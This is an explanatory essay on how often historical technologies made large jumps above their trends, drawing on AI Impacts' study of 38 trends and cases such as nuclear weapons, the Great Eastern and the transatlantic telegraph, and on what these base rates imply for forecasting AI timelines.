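# How often technologies jump: historical base rates and what they imply for AI timelines

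## What a technological discontinuity is and why AI forecasters want a prior for it

A technological discontinuity is a single advance that takes some measure of performance far above its past trend. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), the first atomic bombs raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

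AI forecasters study such cases to estimate how likely AI is to make a similar leap. They also use the history of technology to estimate how long a goal as ambitious as human-level AI should take to reach. In both cases they want a prior, which is the probability they assign before considering evidence specific to the case. For example, a doctor who knows that one in a hundred patients of a certain age has a disease starts from 1% and revises that figure when the test results arrive. The chance of a leap and the time needed to reach a goal are different quantities, but they are easy to confuse.

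### Counting a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term prospects of AI, measures a jump by how many years it puts progress ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count it as a jump when a measure stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once.

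AI Impacts calls a jump worth 10 to 100 years of progress a moderate discontinuity and one worth at least 100 years a large discontinuity. It doesn't count smaller jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses a 2007 jump in chess programs as its illustration, but that jump was worth only a bit over five years, too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

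The number of years of past progress that a jump represents depends heavily on the trend line drawn through earlier data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives round figures for explosives. Relative to the same weight of TNT, their power rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If growth was exponential, power doubled every 500 years, and the rise from 2 to 4,500 took about eleven more doublings' worth of progress, or about 5,600 years. AI Impacts also assumed exponential growth but used its own dates and values, and got about 7,000 years. A straight line through the round figures gives three million, while an exponential that leaves out gunpowder, the oldest point, gives more than 3,000. The exact figure is unreliable, but all of these trend lines put the jump at thousands of years or more.

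Most historical trends are less clear than that one. When the data are few or scattered, a new record can fall far from the best-guess line without being surprising. AI Impacts therefore uses a separate label, "robust discontinuity", for a jump from a past trend clear enough that no plausible extrapolation would have predicted it. A researcher decides each case by judgment rather than with a statistical test.

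Whether a technology jumped also depends on the measure. A new cotton gin could be judged by the cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of workers hurt, and the answer could be different each time. Someone who chooses the measure cleverly enough can find a jump in almost anything. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to one street, over the period when a household there discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer.

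AI Impacts also sets aside firsts that only take a count from zero to one. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, is infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters. The first human-level AI would be a similarly trivial jump in the number of human-level AIs. A more interesting question is whether it would also be a jump in something people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

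### Jumps, changes of slope and waiting times

Whether a measure will jump, whether its rate of progress will change, and when it will reach a goal are separate questions. For example, a measure that stands at 200 and has gained 10 units a year since records began would take 180 years to reach a goal of 2,000 if it continued at that pace.

Now suppose that next year's model beats the trend by 1,000 units, and progress then returns to 10 units a year. The graph shows two parallel lines with a vertical gap between them. The jump equals 100 years of progress at the usual rate, which makes it a large discontinuity, but the goal is still 80 years away.

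Suppose instead that no single model produces a jump, but the pace rises to 40 units a year, four times the old rate, and stays there. The graph is one line with a bend in it. The measure reaches 2,000 in 45 years, which is 35 years sooner than in the example with the jump. This is a change of slope, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump.

Finally, imagine a measure that also stands at 200 but has doubled every year since records began. It passes 2,000 in under four years. Its graph keeps getting steeper, but each new point falls where an extrapolation from the earlier ones would have put it.

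Progress can be very fast without a jump or a change of slope. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but dangerously steep. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, without a jump. People often treat that kind of forecast as a forecast of a jump, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to distinguish the two.

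The distinction is harder to apply to real data than to the toy example. If someone recorded the bending line only once every five years, the first point after the bend would be 200 units higher than the previous one. That is 20 years of progress at the old rate, less the five that passed, so it would be recorded as a moderate discontinuity of 15 years even though nothing had jumped. AI Impacts handles new growth rates with a rule of thumb. It measures one surprising point against the old trend and starts a new trend only after two in a row.

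A jump can also coincide with a change in the rate of progress. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke the airspeed record by a margin that AI Impacts estimates was equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and afterward it rose by 129 miles per hour a year. Grace thinks this pattern is common, and that the faster rate is the more basic event and the jump is only its beginning.

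### What each would mean for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost, a definition close to the one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). A system that could replace a lawyer, a programmer and a bookkeeper, but at ten times their wages, would not qualify. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky meant this term to be broader than AGI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A program that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enough to count as transformative while lacking many human abilities. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before AGI, so a forecast for one can't be used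 as a forecast for the other.

Jumps matter to AI forecasters because much forecasting consists of extending trends. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) describes trend extrapolation as the most widely used statistical forecasting method, and it can work very well. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. A large jump shortly before 1997 would have made the prediction wrong. If a large jump happens shortly before AGI, AGI will come sooner than forecasts based on current trends suggest, and with less warning.

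AI Impacts adds that if AGI arrived through a jump, large shifts in power would arguably be more likely, and research on how to prepare or get a warning would be more useful than research on when the current trend reaches human level. Some scenarios may require a jump, such as a single company or state gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, or a single deployment determining the whole outcome. If large jumps are very unlikely, planning for those scenarios deserves less effort. The timing of a jump also matters, because one that happened decades before AGI, and that every competitor had time to copy, would do little to bring about either scenario.

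A change in the rate of progress is less conspicuous than a jump but may matter as much. The usual worry is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes how long that handover takes, which could be anything from months to decades, from how much faster progress is afterwards. The very speculative estimates it collects for software range from 2 to 20 times the earlier pace. The handover is unlikely to be extremely sudden, because training a new leading model takes about three months and some tasks will be automated before others. Even so, a forecaster who kept extrapolating the old trend would underestimate progress by more each month.

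Estimating the waiting time needs a different kind of thinking, which Davidson illustrates with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field. Once a year they learn the number of researchers and the amount of computing power in use, and that AGI does not exist yet. In 2021, they are asked how likely AGI is by some later year. They can answer without knowing how AI works, by forming a prior over waiting times based on how long comparable projects have taken. This prior ignores everything the field has achieved, as Davidson acknowledges in a shorter summary, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. It is a starting point that should be updated with other evidence.

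### From past cases to a probability

The hermit is taking what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the outside view, which means forecasting from comparable past cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. A family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take can add up the days for plumbing, tiling and so on, or it can take the outside view and ask the neighbours how long theirs took. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases. If four out of ten ran more than a month late, the base rate of such delays is 40%.

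The choice of reference class leaves most of the room for disagreement. Davidson considers AGI both as an ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build and as a development that would transform work and society. These two classes may give different answers. How researchers select cases also matters. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the frequency it found is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

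A natural way to model waiting times is with a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Davidson first counts 64 years of failure to build AGI, from 1956 to 2020, and uses a standard formula to turn them into a hazard rate of 1 in 66 for the following year. The hazard rate falls slightly each year after that, and the cumulative chance of AGI reaches about 20% by the end of 2036. He then rejects this figure as too high, because the formula assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying. Forecasters also need a separate estimate of how often trends jump if they want to predict whether AGI will come through smooth progress or a sudden leap, since a hazard rate only covers when it will arrive.

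### Where the question came from

Researchers concerned with the risks of AI had disagreed for years about how abruptly it would progress. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as expecting sudden progress and people around Open Philanthropy as expecting gradual progress. One argument for sudden progress, given in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, is that algorithms don't need factories, so in principle they could improve as fast as a lucky researcher can think.

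Nuclear weapons came up often in these arguments and sometimes caused confusion, which Grace (2015) tried to clear up in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had compared AI to a nuclear pile because little happens as fissile material accumulates until it reaches a critical mass, and then the reaction goes too fast for the people who assembled it to keep up. An AI that could improve itself might behave similarly. But this behavior of individual piles is separate from the leap of thousands of years of progress in the history of explosives, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. Grace warned readers who half remembered both facts not to conclude that AI was especially likely to arrive abruptly.

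One memorable case shows that jumps can happen, but estimating how often they happen requires more cases. AI Impacts published its study of nuclear weapons on 31 December 2014 and a page for the wider investigation on 2 February 2015. It undertook the investigation partly because evidence might help settle the disagreement. It knew of only two good examples at the time, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, plus a moderate one, and it offered $50 to $500 for each good new one. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015), in *Discover* magazine, gave the practical reason for the search, which was that a steady rise of AI could give societies time to adapt and a sudden one might not. Three years later, in AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace was still disappointed by how rarely anyone in the debate had changed anyone else's mind.

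Several kinds of evidence have accumulated since. Some researchers searched for jumps and studied the history of those they found. Others sampled technologies whether or not they had jumped, or collected waiting times for ambitious engineering projects and mathematical conjectures. There are also theoretical arguments about whether AI should follow the historical pattern, direct measurements of AI progress, and a growing record of forecasts that can be checked against what happened.

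## A search for jumps in 38 historical trends

The main evidence on how often technologies jump comes from an investigation that AI Impacts opened in 2015 and last revised substantially in April 2020. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo gathered data on 38 measures of progress, from the span of the longest bridge to the price of books, and looked for jumps in each. They found that 12 of the 38, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump, meaning one that clearly broke from an established trend and was worth a century or more of progress. This share is not the probability that a technology will jump, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and the size of a jump often depends on which curve they drew through the earlier data.

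### From a suggestion to a number of years

The researchers first collected about ninety suggestions by offering a bounty, asking on Facebook and Quora, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. At the end of 2019, AI Impacts had still not started or not finished investigating around fifty of them. The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing which trends to investigate, but they favored those that seemed likely to contain a jump and had clear data that was easy to find.

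Next they chose what to measure, based mostly on which records existed. They recorded the highest value they were confident of, so if sources gave a range of 10 to 12, they recorded 10.

They then estimated how fast the measure had been improving before each new point. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly had another shape, and they did not usually search for a better fit. In ambiguous cases they leaned toward an exponential. They could also leave out early data, so if a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a 1992 record only with progress since 1967.

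Converting the new record into years is simple arithmetic. On a straight trend, the size of the jump is:

(new value − last value) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed

For the earlier example of a rise from 600 units to 800, that gives 200 ÷ 2 − 5, or 95 years. On an exponential trend with yearly growth rate g, the formula uses logarithms:

ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ ln(1 + g) − years elapsed

At a level of 600, two units a year is annual growth of a third of a percent. If that percentage had stayed constant, the same advance would be a jump of about 81 years. The linear and exponential trends nearly agree here because the measure rose by only a third, but they can differ enormously when it rises a thousandfold.

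The researchers skipped this calculation for any point that had fewer than two earlier points to form a trend, or where they suspected that earlier records were missing.

The last step was to judge whether each jump was robust. For example, the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from five meters to thirteen when the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 meters in about 2650 BC. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* reports this as a jump of about 9,000 years. Some forty years later, the Meidum Pyramid reached almost 92 meters, a further jump of about 1,000 years. Grace accepted the Djoser jump as robust but not the Meidum one, because it was unclear how the trend should continue after a jump as large as Djoser's.

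### What the search found

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years in the 38 trends, which fall into 21 broad areas, such as ship size and explosives.

| | All jumps (10 years or more) | Large jumps (100 years or more) | Robust jumps | Large robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |
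| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

There are more jumps than events because one event can move several measures at once. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, was a jump in how fast both passengers and bombs could cross. Since anyone can invent more measures of much the same thing, Grace considers the number of events more interesting. She judged only 14 of the 39 large jumps robust, so most of the apparent leaps of a century's progress were not clear breaks from a trend.

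AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the ten events behind the large robust jumps. The sizes below come from AI Impacts' separate studies of each trend.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | Ship size | about 400 |
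| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude reached by any man-made means | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
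| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Five more events produced robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. They were the warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956, small pellets that scientists shot into orbit around the sun in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai in 2009. Grace did not consider the jumps from the other 48 events robust.

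Eighteen trends had no jump of even ten years. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications lines rose smoothly, as did the two AI measures in the collection, for chess and image recognition.

Grace had thought jumps were rarer than the results showed, partly because so many promising suggestions turned out not to be jumps. She changed her mind after the researchers came across many jumps where they had not particularly been looking, and concluded that they had been bad at guessing where jumps would be. A more systematic method also found many unremarkable jumps that nobody would have noticed by eye, and she was less sure how much those matter.

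By her quick count, the rate of progress also changed fairly sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She had not measured this carefully, but if the pattern holds up, someone who sees a jump in a trend should also expect faster progress afterward.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The ship *Great Eastern* best illustrates how much the fitted curve matters. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refueling. When it launched in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship.

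AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships, for which records go back to 1637, because the researchers had no long record of ship sizes in general. The comparison is fairly reasonable, since three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships. The world's largest ship can never have been smaller than the Navy's largest, so if the two were almost the same size in the 1850s, the overall record can't have been rising much faster than the Navy's up to then.

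On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. A jump of 416 years implies that tonnage had been growing by only about 0.4% a year. Even with an exponential trend, the size of the jump depends on the starting date. The Navy's record grew about twice as fast between 1804 and 1852, and a trend based on those years alone would put the ship only about 200 years ahead.

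The shape of the curve matters far more. The Navy's ships were growing faster than exponentially, and their tonnage roughly fits this formula, where c and d are constants:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

In the Navy's data, 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls over time in roughly a straight line, which hits zero in about 1869. At that point, this curve gives ships of infinite size. Growth that heads for infinity at a definite date is called hyperbolic.

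On the hyperbolic trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in weight. But the tonnage curve reaches infinity in 1869, so no ship launched in 1858, however large, could have been more than 11 years ahead. For Navy ships, AI Impacts finds eleven jumps in tonnage and six in weight with linear and exponential trends, but none of more than ten years with hyperbolic ones. HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two armored warships with iron hulls, drops from 77 years ahead in tonnage to nine.

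Neither curve is obviously the right one. The hyperbola fits the Navy's records better, but it can't have remained correct for long, and exponential growth is much more common in technology. It is hard to regard the *Great Eastern* as roughly on schedule, because on many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years. Still, the figure of 400 years depends heavily on how slowly warships had been growing.

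Ignoring the earlier trend also gives a jump of about forty years. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study, looks at ship length. The *Great Eastern* was 211 meters long, almost twice as long as earlier ships, and a longer ship did not appear until 1899, so Sempere calls it a jump of 41 years. This method avoids having to choose a curve for the earlier trend, but it depends on what people built afterward. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and its record may have lasted partly because nobody wanted to repeat an expensive failure.

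Similar problems arise with other measures. Around 1870, travelers going around the world switched from long sailing expeditions to liners and trains. Sempere puts the jump at 740 years if past progress is treated as a steady reduction in days, and at 1,986 years if it is treated as a steady percentage reduction. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are one year and 27.5 years, so whether it counts as a jump depends on the scale.

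The size of the jump in Gagarin's altitude record depends just as much on the choice of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), a study added after the main count, puts the record 23 years ahead of the trend for rocket planes. The most recent of those planes, the X-15, had been improving faster than the others, and the record was only five years ahead of the X-15's own trend. AI Impacts prefers the longer trend because the X-15 had set just two records by then, one of them two weeks before Gagarin's flight.

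The history of bridge span length fits neither a straight line nor an exponential. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) splits it into five periods, fits a straight line to each, and finds eight jumps. Only five of the eight were still jumps with all the other straight lines the researchers tried. The George Washington Bridge was one of the five, but its jump of 132 years isn't far above the threshold for a large jump, and a somewhat steeper line would put it below.

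The whole collection has the same weakness. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and Grace reports that all ten had jumps. Trends with one consistent shape were only about half as likely to have any. Some of the 88 jumps therefore probably reflect a badly fitting curve rather than a sudden advance. Counting only robust jumps should remove many of these, but not necessarily all, and the *Great Eastern* is on the list of ten.

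### Slow trends and missing records

A jump can be worth an enormous number of years because the advance was impressive or because almost nothing had been happening before.

The Eiffel Tower, at 300 meters, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, because that record had barely risen since the pyramids. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures standing at the time. That height had sometimes fallen over the centuries as several of the tallest church spires were lost, and builders had more recently been raising it again.

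Ancient and early modern data make this problem worse. When few records survive, the earlier rate may be little more than a guess, and gradual progress between two surviving records looks like a single leap. Ordinary variation can also look like progress. The largest jump in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* is Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, which was much faster than his first and 1,465 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts doesn't think this reflects better technology. Crossing times varied, the crew had gained experience, and Columbus was now aiming for the place he reached. The same voyage appears in the trends for messages and military payloads, so it accounts for three of the 39 large jumps.

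Two more jumps come from balloons. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), flights in 1784 and 1803 are each more than 1,000 years ahead of a trend that starts with how high a person can throw a rock and includes debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280. The researchers checked that the 1784 flight would still be a large jump if the earlier rate had been ten times higher. The jump therefore remains despite the guesswork in the early data, but the exact figure of 1,032 years is hard to take seriously.

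Another four large jumps come from estimates of how many books Europeans produced, which have data points only every fifty or a hundred years. A data point a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising in such a noisy series. Columbus, the balloons and the books together account for nine of the 25 large jumps that Grace did not judge robust.

Poor data can also hide jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead of trend, compared with 10 to 25 years for Eli Whitney's gin of 1793. The researchers left out the 1747 and 1788 gins because they suspected that their data was missing earlier machines.

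Missing records could affect even the ten events in the list. The Paris Gun was 227 years ahead of trend, and the previous gun in the data dates from 1914, four years earlier. If other guns had raised the record steadily in between, there would have been a jump of more than fifty years each year, which is moderate rather than large. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that it missed enough guns to make the jump smaller than that. Grace expects many small errors in the collection but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

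### What the 32% measures

The researchers found large robust jumps in 12 of the 38 technologies (32%), but this doesn't imply that about a third of all technologies have had one, because the sample wasn't random. They asked people to suggest jumps and looked into the suggestions that seemed promising. Sempere makes the same point about the *Great Eastern*, which came to his attention because it was surprising, and suggests working through a list of the branches of engineering instead. He later assembled a sample of 50 technologies, and in *A prior for technological discontinuities* he compares his results with the 32%.

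AI Impacts calls its figure a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, though it is hard to say how loose. If Grace is right that the researchers were bad at guessing where jumps would be, their sample may be closer to an ordinary one than a search for jumps would suggest. But the 16 of the 38 measures that are features of products, such as the size of a ship, had far more jumps than the rest. Grace takes this as some evidence that the researchers did manage to pick trends that were more likely to have jumps.

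By contrast, the short periods the researchers examined would tend to lower the share of trends with jumps. They followed superconductors only up to 1993, for example, and a jump outside the period they checked would not be counted. For seven trends, they had so little data that they could usually assess only a single development. They found no jumps in these seven, but that is weak evidence that the technologies never jumped. Without them, the share with a large robust jump would be about 12 in 31, or 39%. The 32% is therefore an upper bound only for periods like those in the collection. A technology followed from its invention to the present could be more likely to have jumped at least once.

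Some of the 38 trends also overlap, so they are not 38 separate pieces of evidence. Four measure the height of buildings and other structures, and three measure the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 12 trends with a large robust jump, and the *Great Eastern* accounts for two. If we count areas instead of trends, the ten events fall in 9 of 21 areas (43%), or 7 of 19 (37%) if the three kinds of Atlantic crossing count as one area. Both percentages are close to the 32% for trends, but with only about twenty areas, luck could easily have moved them ten points in either direction.

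### Rates per year, per record and per trend

The researchers followed some trends for decades and others for millennia, so the 32% can't be used to estimate how likely a jump is within a given period, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know. AI Impacts gives several other figures for large robust jumps, each of which measures something different.

| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
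|---|---|---|
| Share of trends with at least one jump | 32% | Did this measure jump at some time in the period examined? |
| Jumps per year, averaged over trends | 0.1% | How often does a typical trend in the collection jump? |
| Jumps per year, all years pooled | about 0.02% | How many jumps are there per year of data? |
| Share of new data points that are jumps | 1.4% | How likely is the next data point to be a jump? |
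| Share of total progress | 14% | How much of the improvement came from jumps? |

The two yearly rates differ by a factor of five because of the ancient data. Suppose one trend had a single jump in 100 years and another had one in 10,000 years. Their rates are 1% and 0.01% a year, which average about 0.5%. If the years are pooled, there are two jumps in 10,100 years, or about 0.02% a year. Pooling gives the longest trends the most weight, and in this collection those trends include thousands of years with hardly any data. The 0.1% rate is less distorted by those years, although it gives a trend with a short history that happened to include a jump the same weight as a long one.

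The forecast can depend heavily on which rate is used. If a measure improves once a year for the next 30 years, the chance of at least one large robust jump is 0.6% at a rate of 0.02% a year, 3% at 0.1% a year, and 34% at 1.4% per data point. The last figure is high because most trends in the collection went many years without a new record, so each record covered a longer period of progress. The per-data-point rate would be even more misleading for AI benchmarks, where new records can come several times a year. For a question about a period of years, 0.1% a year is the most sensible starting point of the three, though it is probably too high for an ordinary technology because of how the trends were selected.

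Only 2 of the 12 trends with a large robust jump had another, so there is no sign that one makes the next more likely. Among those 12 trends, large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.2% per year and made up an average of 4.9% of data points. These averages don't justify a higher rate for a measure that has already jumped, because leaving out every trend without a jump would raise them even if jumps happened at random. With all 88 jumps included, 14 of 20 trends had at least two, but many of those jumps come from trends that no simple curve fit well.

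Even in a collection chosen for its jumps, large robust jumps supplied only 14% of the progress on an average trend. Among the trends that had such a jump, the share was 38%, and a forecaster who had extended the old trend would have missed much of the progress.

All of these rates are based on jumps measured in years of past progress, so a fast-moving technology needs a much larger improvement than a slow one to register the same jump. When ships were growing by 0.4% a year, a ship about 50% larger than expected was a century ahead of trend. If a measure doubles every year, a new development has to be about a thousand times above trend to be ten years ahead, and about 10^30 times above trend to be a century ahead. A sudden tenfold improvement over that trend would equal just over three years of progress, which is too little for AI Impacts to count, even though people in the field would notice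 it.

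## What caused the historical jumps and which measures show them

A count of past jumps is more useful if we also know their causes, which may or may not be present in the next case. Four possible causes come up repeatedly: a new physical principle, a sudden rise in spending, a threshold in nature, and a measure that nobody had been trying hard to improve. Whether an invention counts as a jump also depends on the measure, because the same invention can be thousands of years ahead of trend on one and roughly on schedule on another.

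### Nuclear weapons

The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive power per kilogram, and most of this jump came from physics. A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging atoms, while a nuclear one releases it from their nuclei. Nuclear energy is typically about a hundred thousand times greater per kilogram, with no energy sources in between, according to Grace's *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015). In her table of energy sources, the weakest nuclear source holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the strongest chemical one.

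A new technology can still start out weak if its first version makes poor use of the principle behind it. Jet-powered cars can go much faster than piston-engine cars, but the first ones to beat the piston cars were not much faster. Grace suspects that nuclear weapons couldn't start out weak, because a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of uranium or plutonium, the critical mass. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of only 10 tons of TNT. Another reader answered that the Davy Crockett looks much less weak judged by power per unit of weight, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been any easier to build in 1945.

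The critical mass can't explain much of the jump in explosive power. As Grace points out, physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. Even if they had built steadily stronger bombs throughout those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress, at the previous rate, each year.

A comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, gives another reason the first bombs were so good. Their designers already had the theory, so they could calculate the maximum possible yield and work toward it. Early steam engines, by contrast, were terrible. Thomas Savery built the first commercial one in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot published the theory of how efficient such engines could be.

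The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace guesses that much of it went toward finishing sooner. Around half the money was spent on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, and other countries later built their own bombs for much less. If Grace is right, a slower, cheaper project would have produced a similar jump later.

The jump disappears if we ask how much explosive power a dollar could buy. AI Impacts put together these rough estimates, in 2014 dollars:

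| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early atomic bomb | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 bombs that the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of the atomic bombs, because the 1920 prices cover only the explosive material and not the rest of the weapon. AI Impacts also has no long series of earlier prices, so it can't calculate how many years of earlier progress a jump would represent. Still, nuclear weapons do not seem to have been cheap at first, though they later became far cheaper per ton.

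### The transatlantic telegraph

Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable, every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and even the fastest crossings took over a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that, for a 140-character message, the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend and its 1866 replacement another 1,335 years ahead.

The first cable barely worked. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer raised the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after 400 messages.

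Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster than the first cable for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable was therefore a jump of two thousand years for short messages and possibly no progress for long ones. AI Impacts says it chose a message length of 140 characters somewhat arbitrarily.

The measure is also narrow because it counts only messages that cross the Atlantic. People were already using telegraphs on land, but that progress could not affect the record until someone laid a transatlantic cable. A broader measure multiplies the amount of information a line can carry by the distance it can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of even ten years on this measure between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since warned that the study contains uncorrected errors, though it expects the conclusion to hold.

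The businessman Cyrus Field may have changed the date of the telegraph cable by years. He led all five attempts to lay it, put in his own money, and kept raising more after others had lost interest. But Grace thinks he made little difference to the size of either jump.

### The Pyramid of Djoser

The Pyramid of Djoser was about 9,000 years ahead of a trend based on very few buildings. A World Economic Forum timeline (2019) goes from the Tower of Jericho to a temple platform at Uruk, in Sumer, nearly 4,000 years later, and then to Djoser. The Uruk platform's height is also uncertain. It is recorded as 13 meters, but Grace notes that the temple on top looks about as tall as the platform itself. Djoser, at 62.5 meters, would still be more than twice their combined height.

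The Egyptians broke the record four more times in about a hundred years and reached 146.5 meters. Then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. This long pause suggests that height depended more on whether a ruler wanted an enormous monument and could pay for it than on what builders knew how to do, though the height records alone can't confirm this.

### High-temperature superconductors

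A superconductor loses all its electrical resistance when it gets cold enough. Physicists discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911. It has to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year and stayed below 30 kelvin. The leading theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out anything much higher.

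In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at 35 kelvin, which was unexpected under existing theory but only 26 years ahead of the trend. The big jump came a year later with a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this jump at 140 years ahead of the trend, because the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took only one.

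The record then rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate. AI Impacts dates the new trend from 1986, so this average probably includes the jump itself. Even so, the discovery opened up a class of materials, and other materials in that class soon pushed the record past 130 kelvin.

### Printing and penicillin

Around 1439, Johannes Gutenberg worked out how to cast metal type quickly, which made mass-producing books possible. The most natural measure of his achievement would be pages produced per worker per hour, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* found no such data from before the press. It instead uses the number of books produced in Western Europe and the price of books in England.

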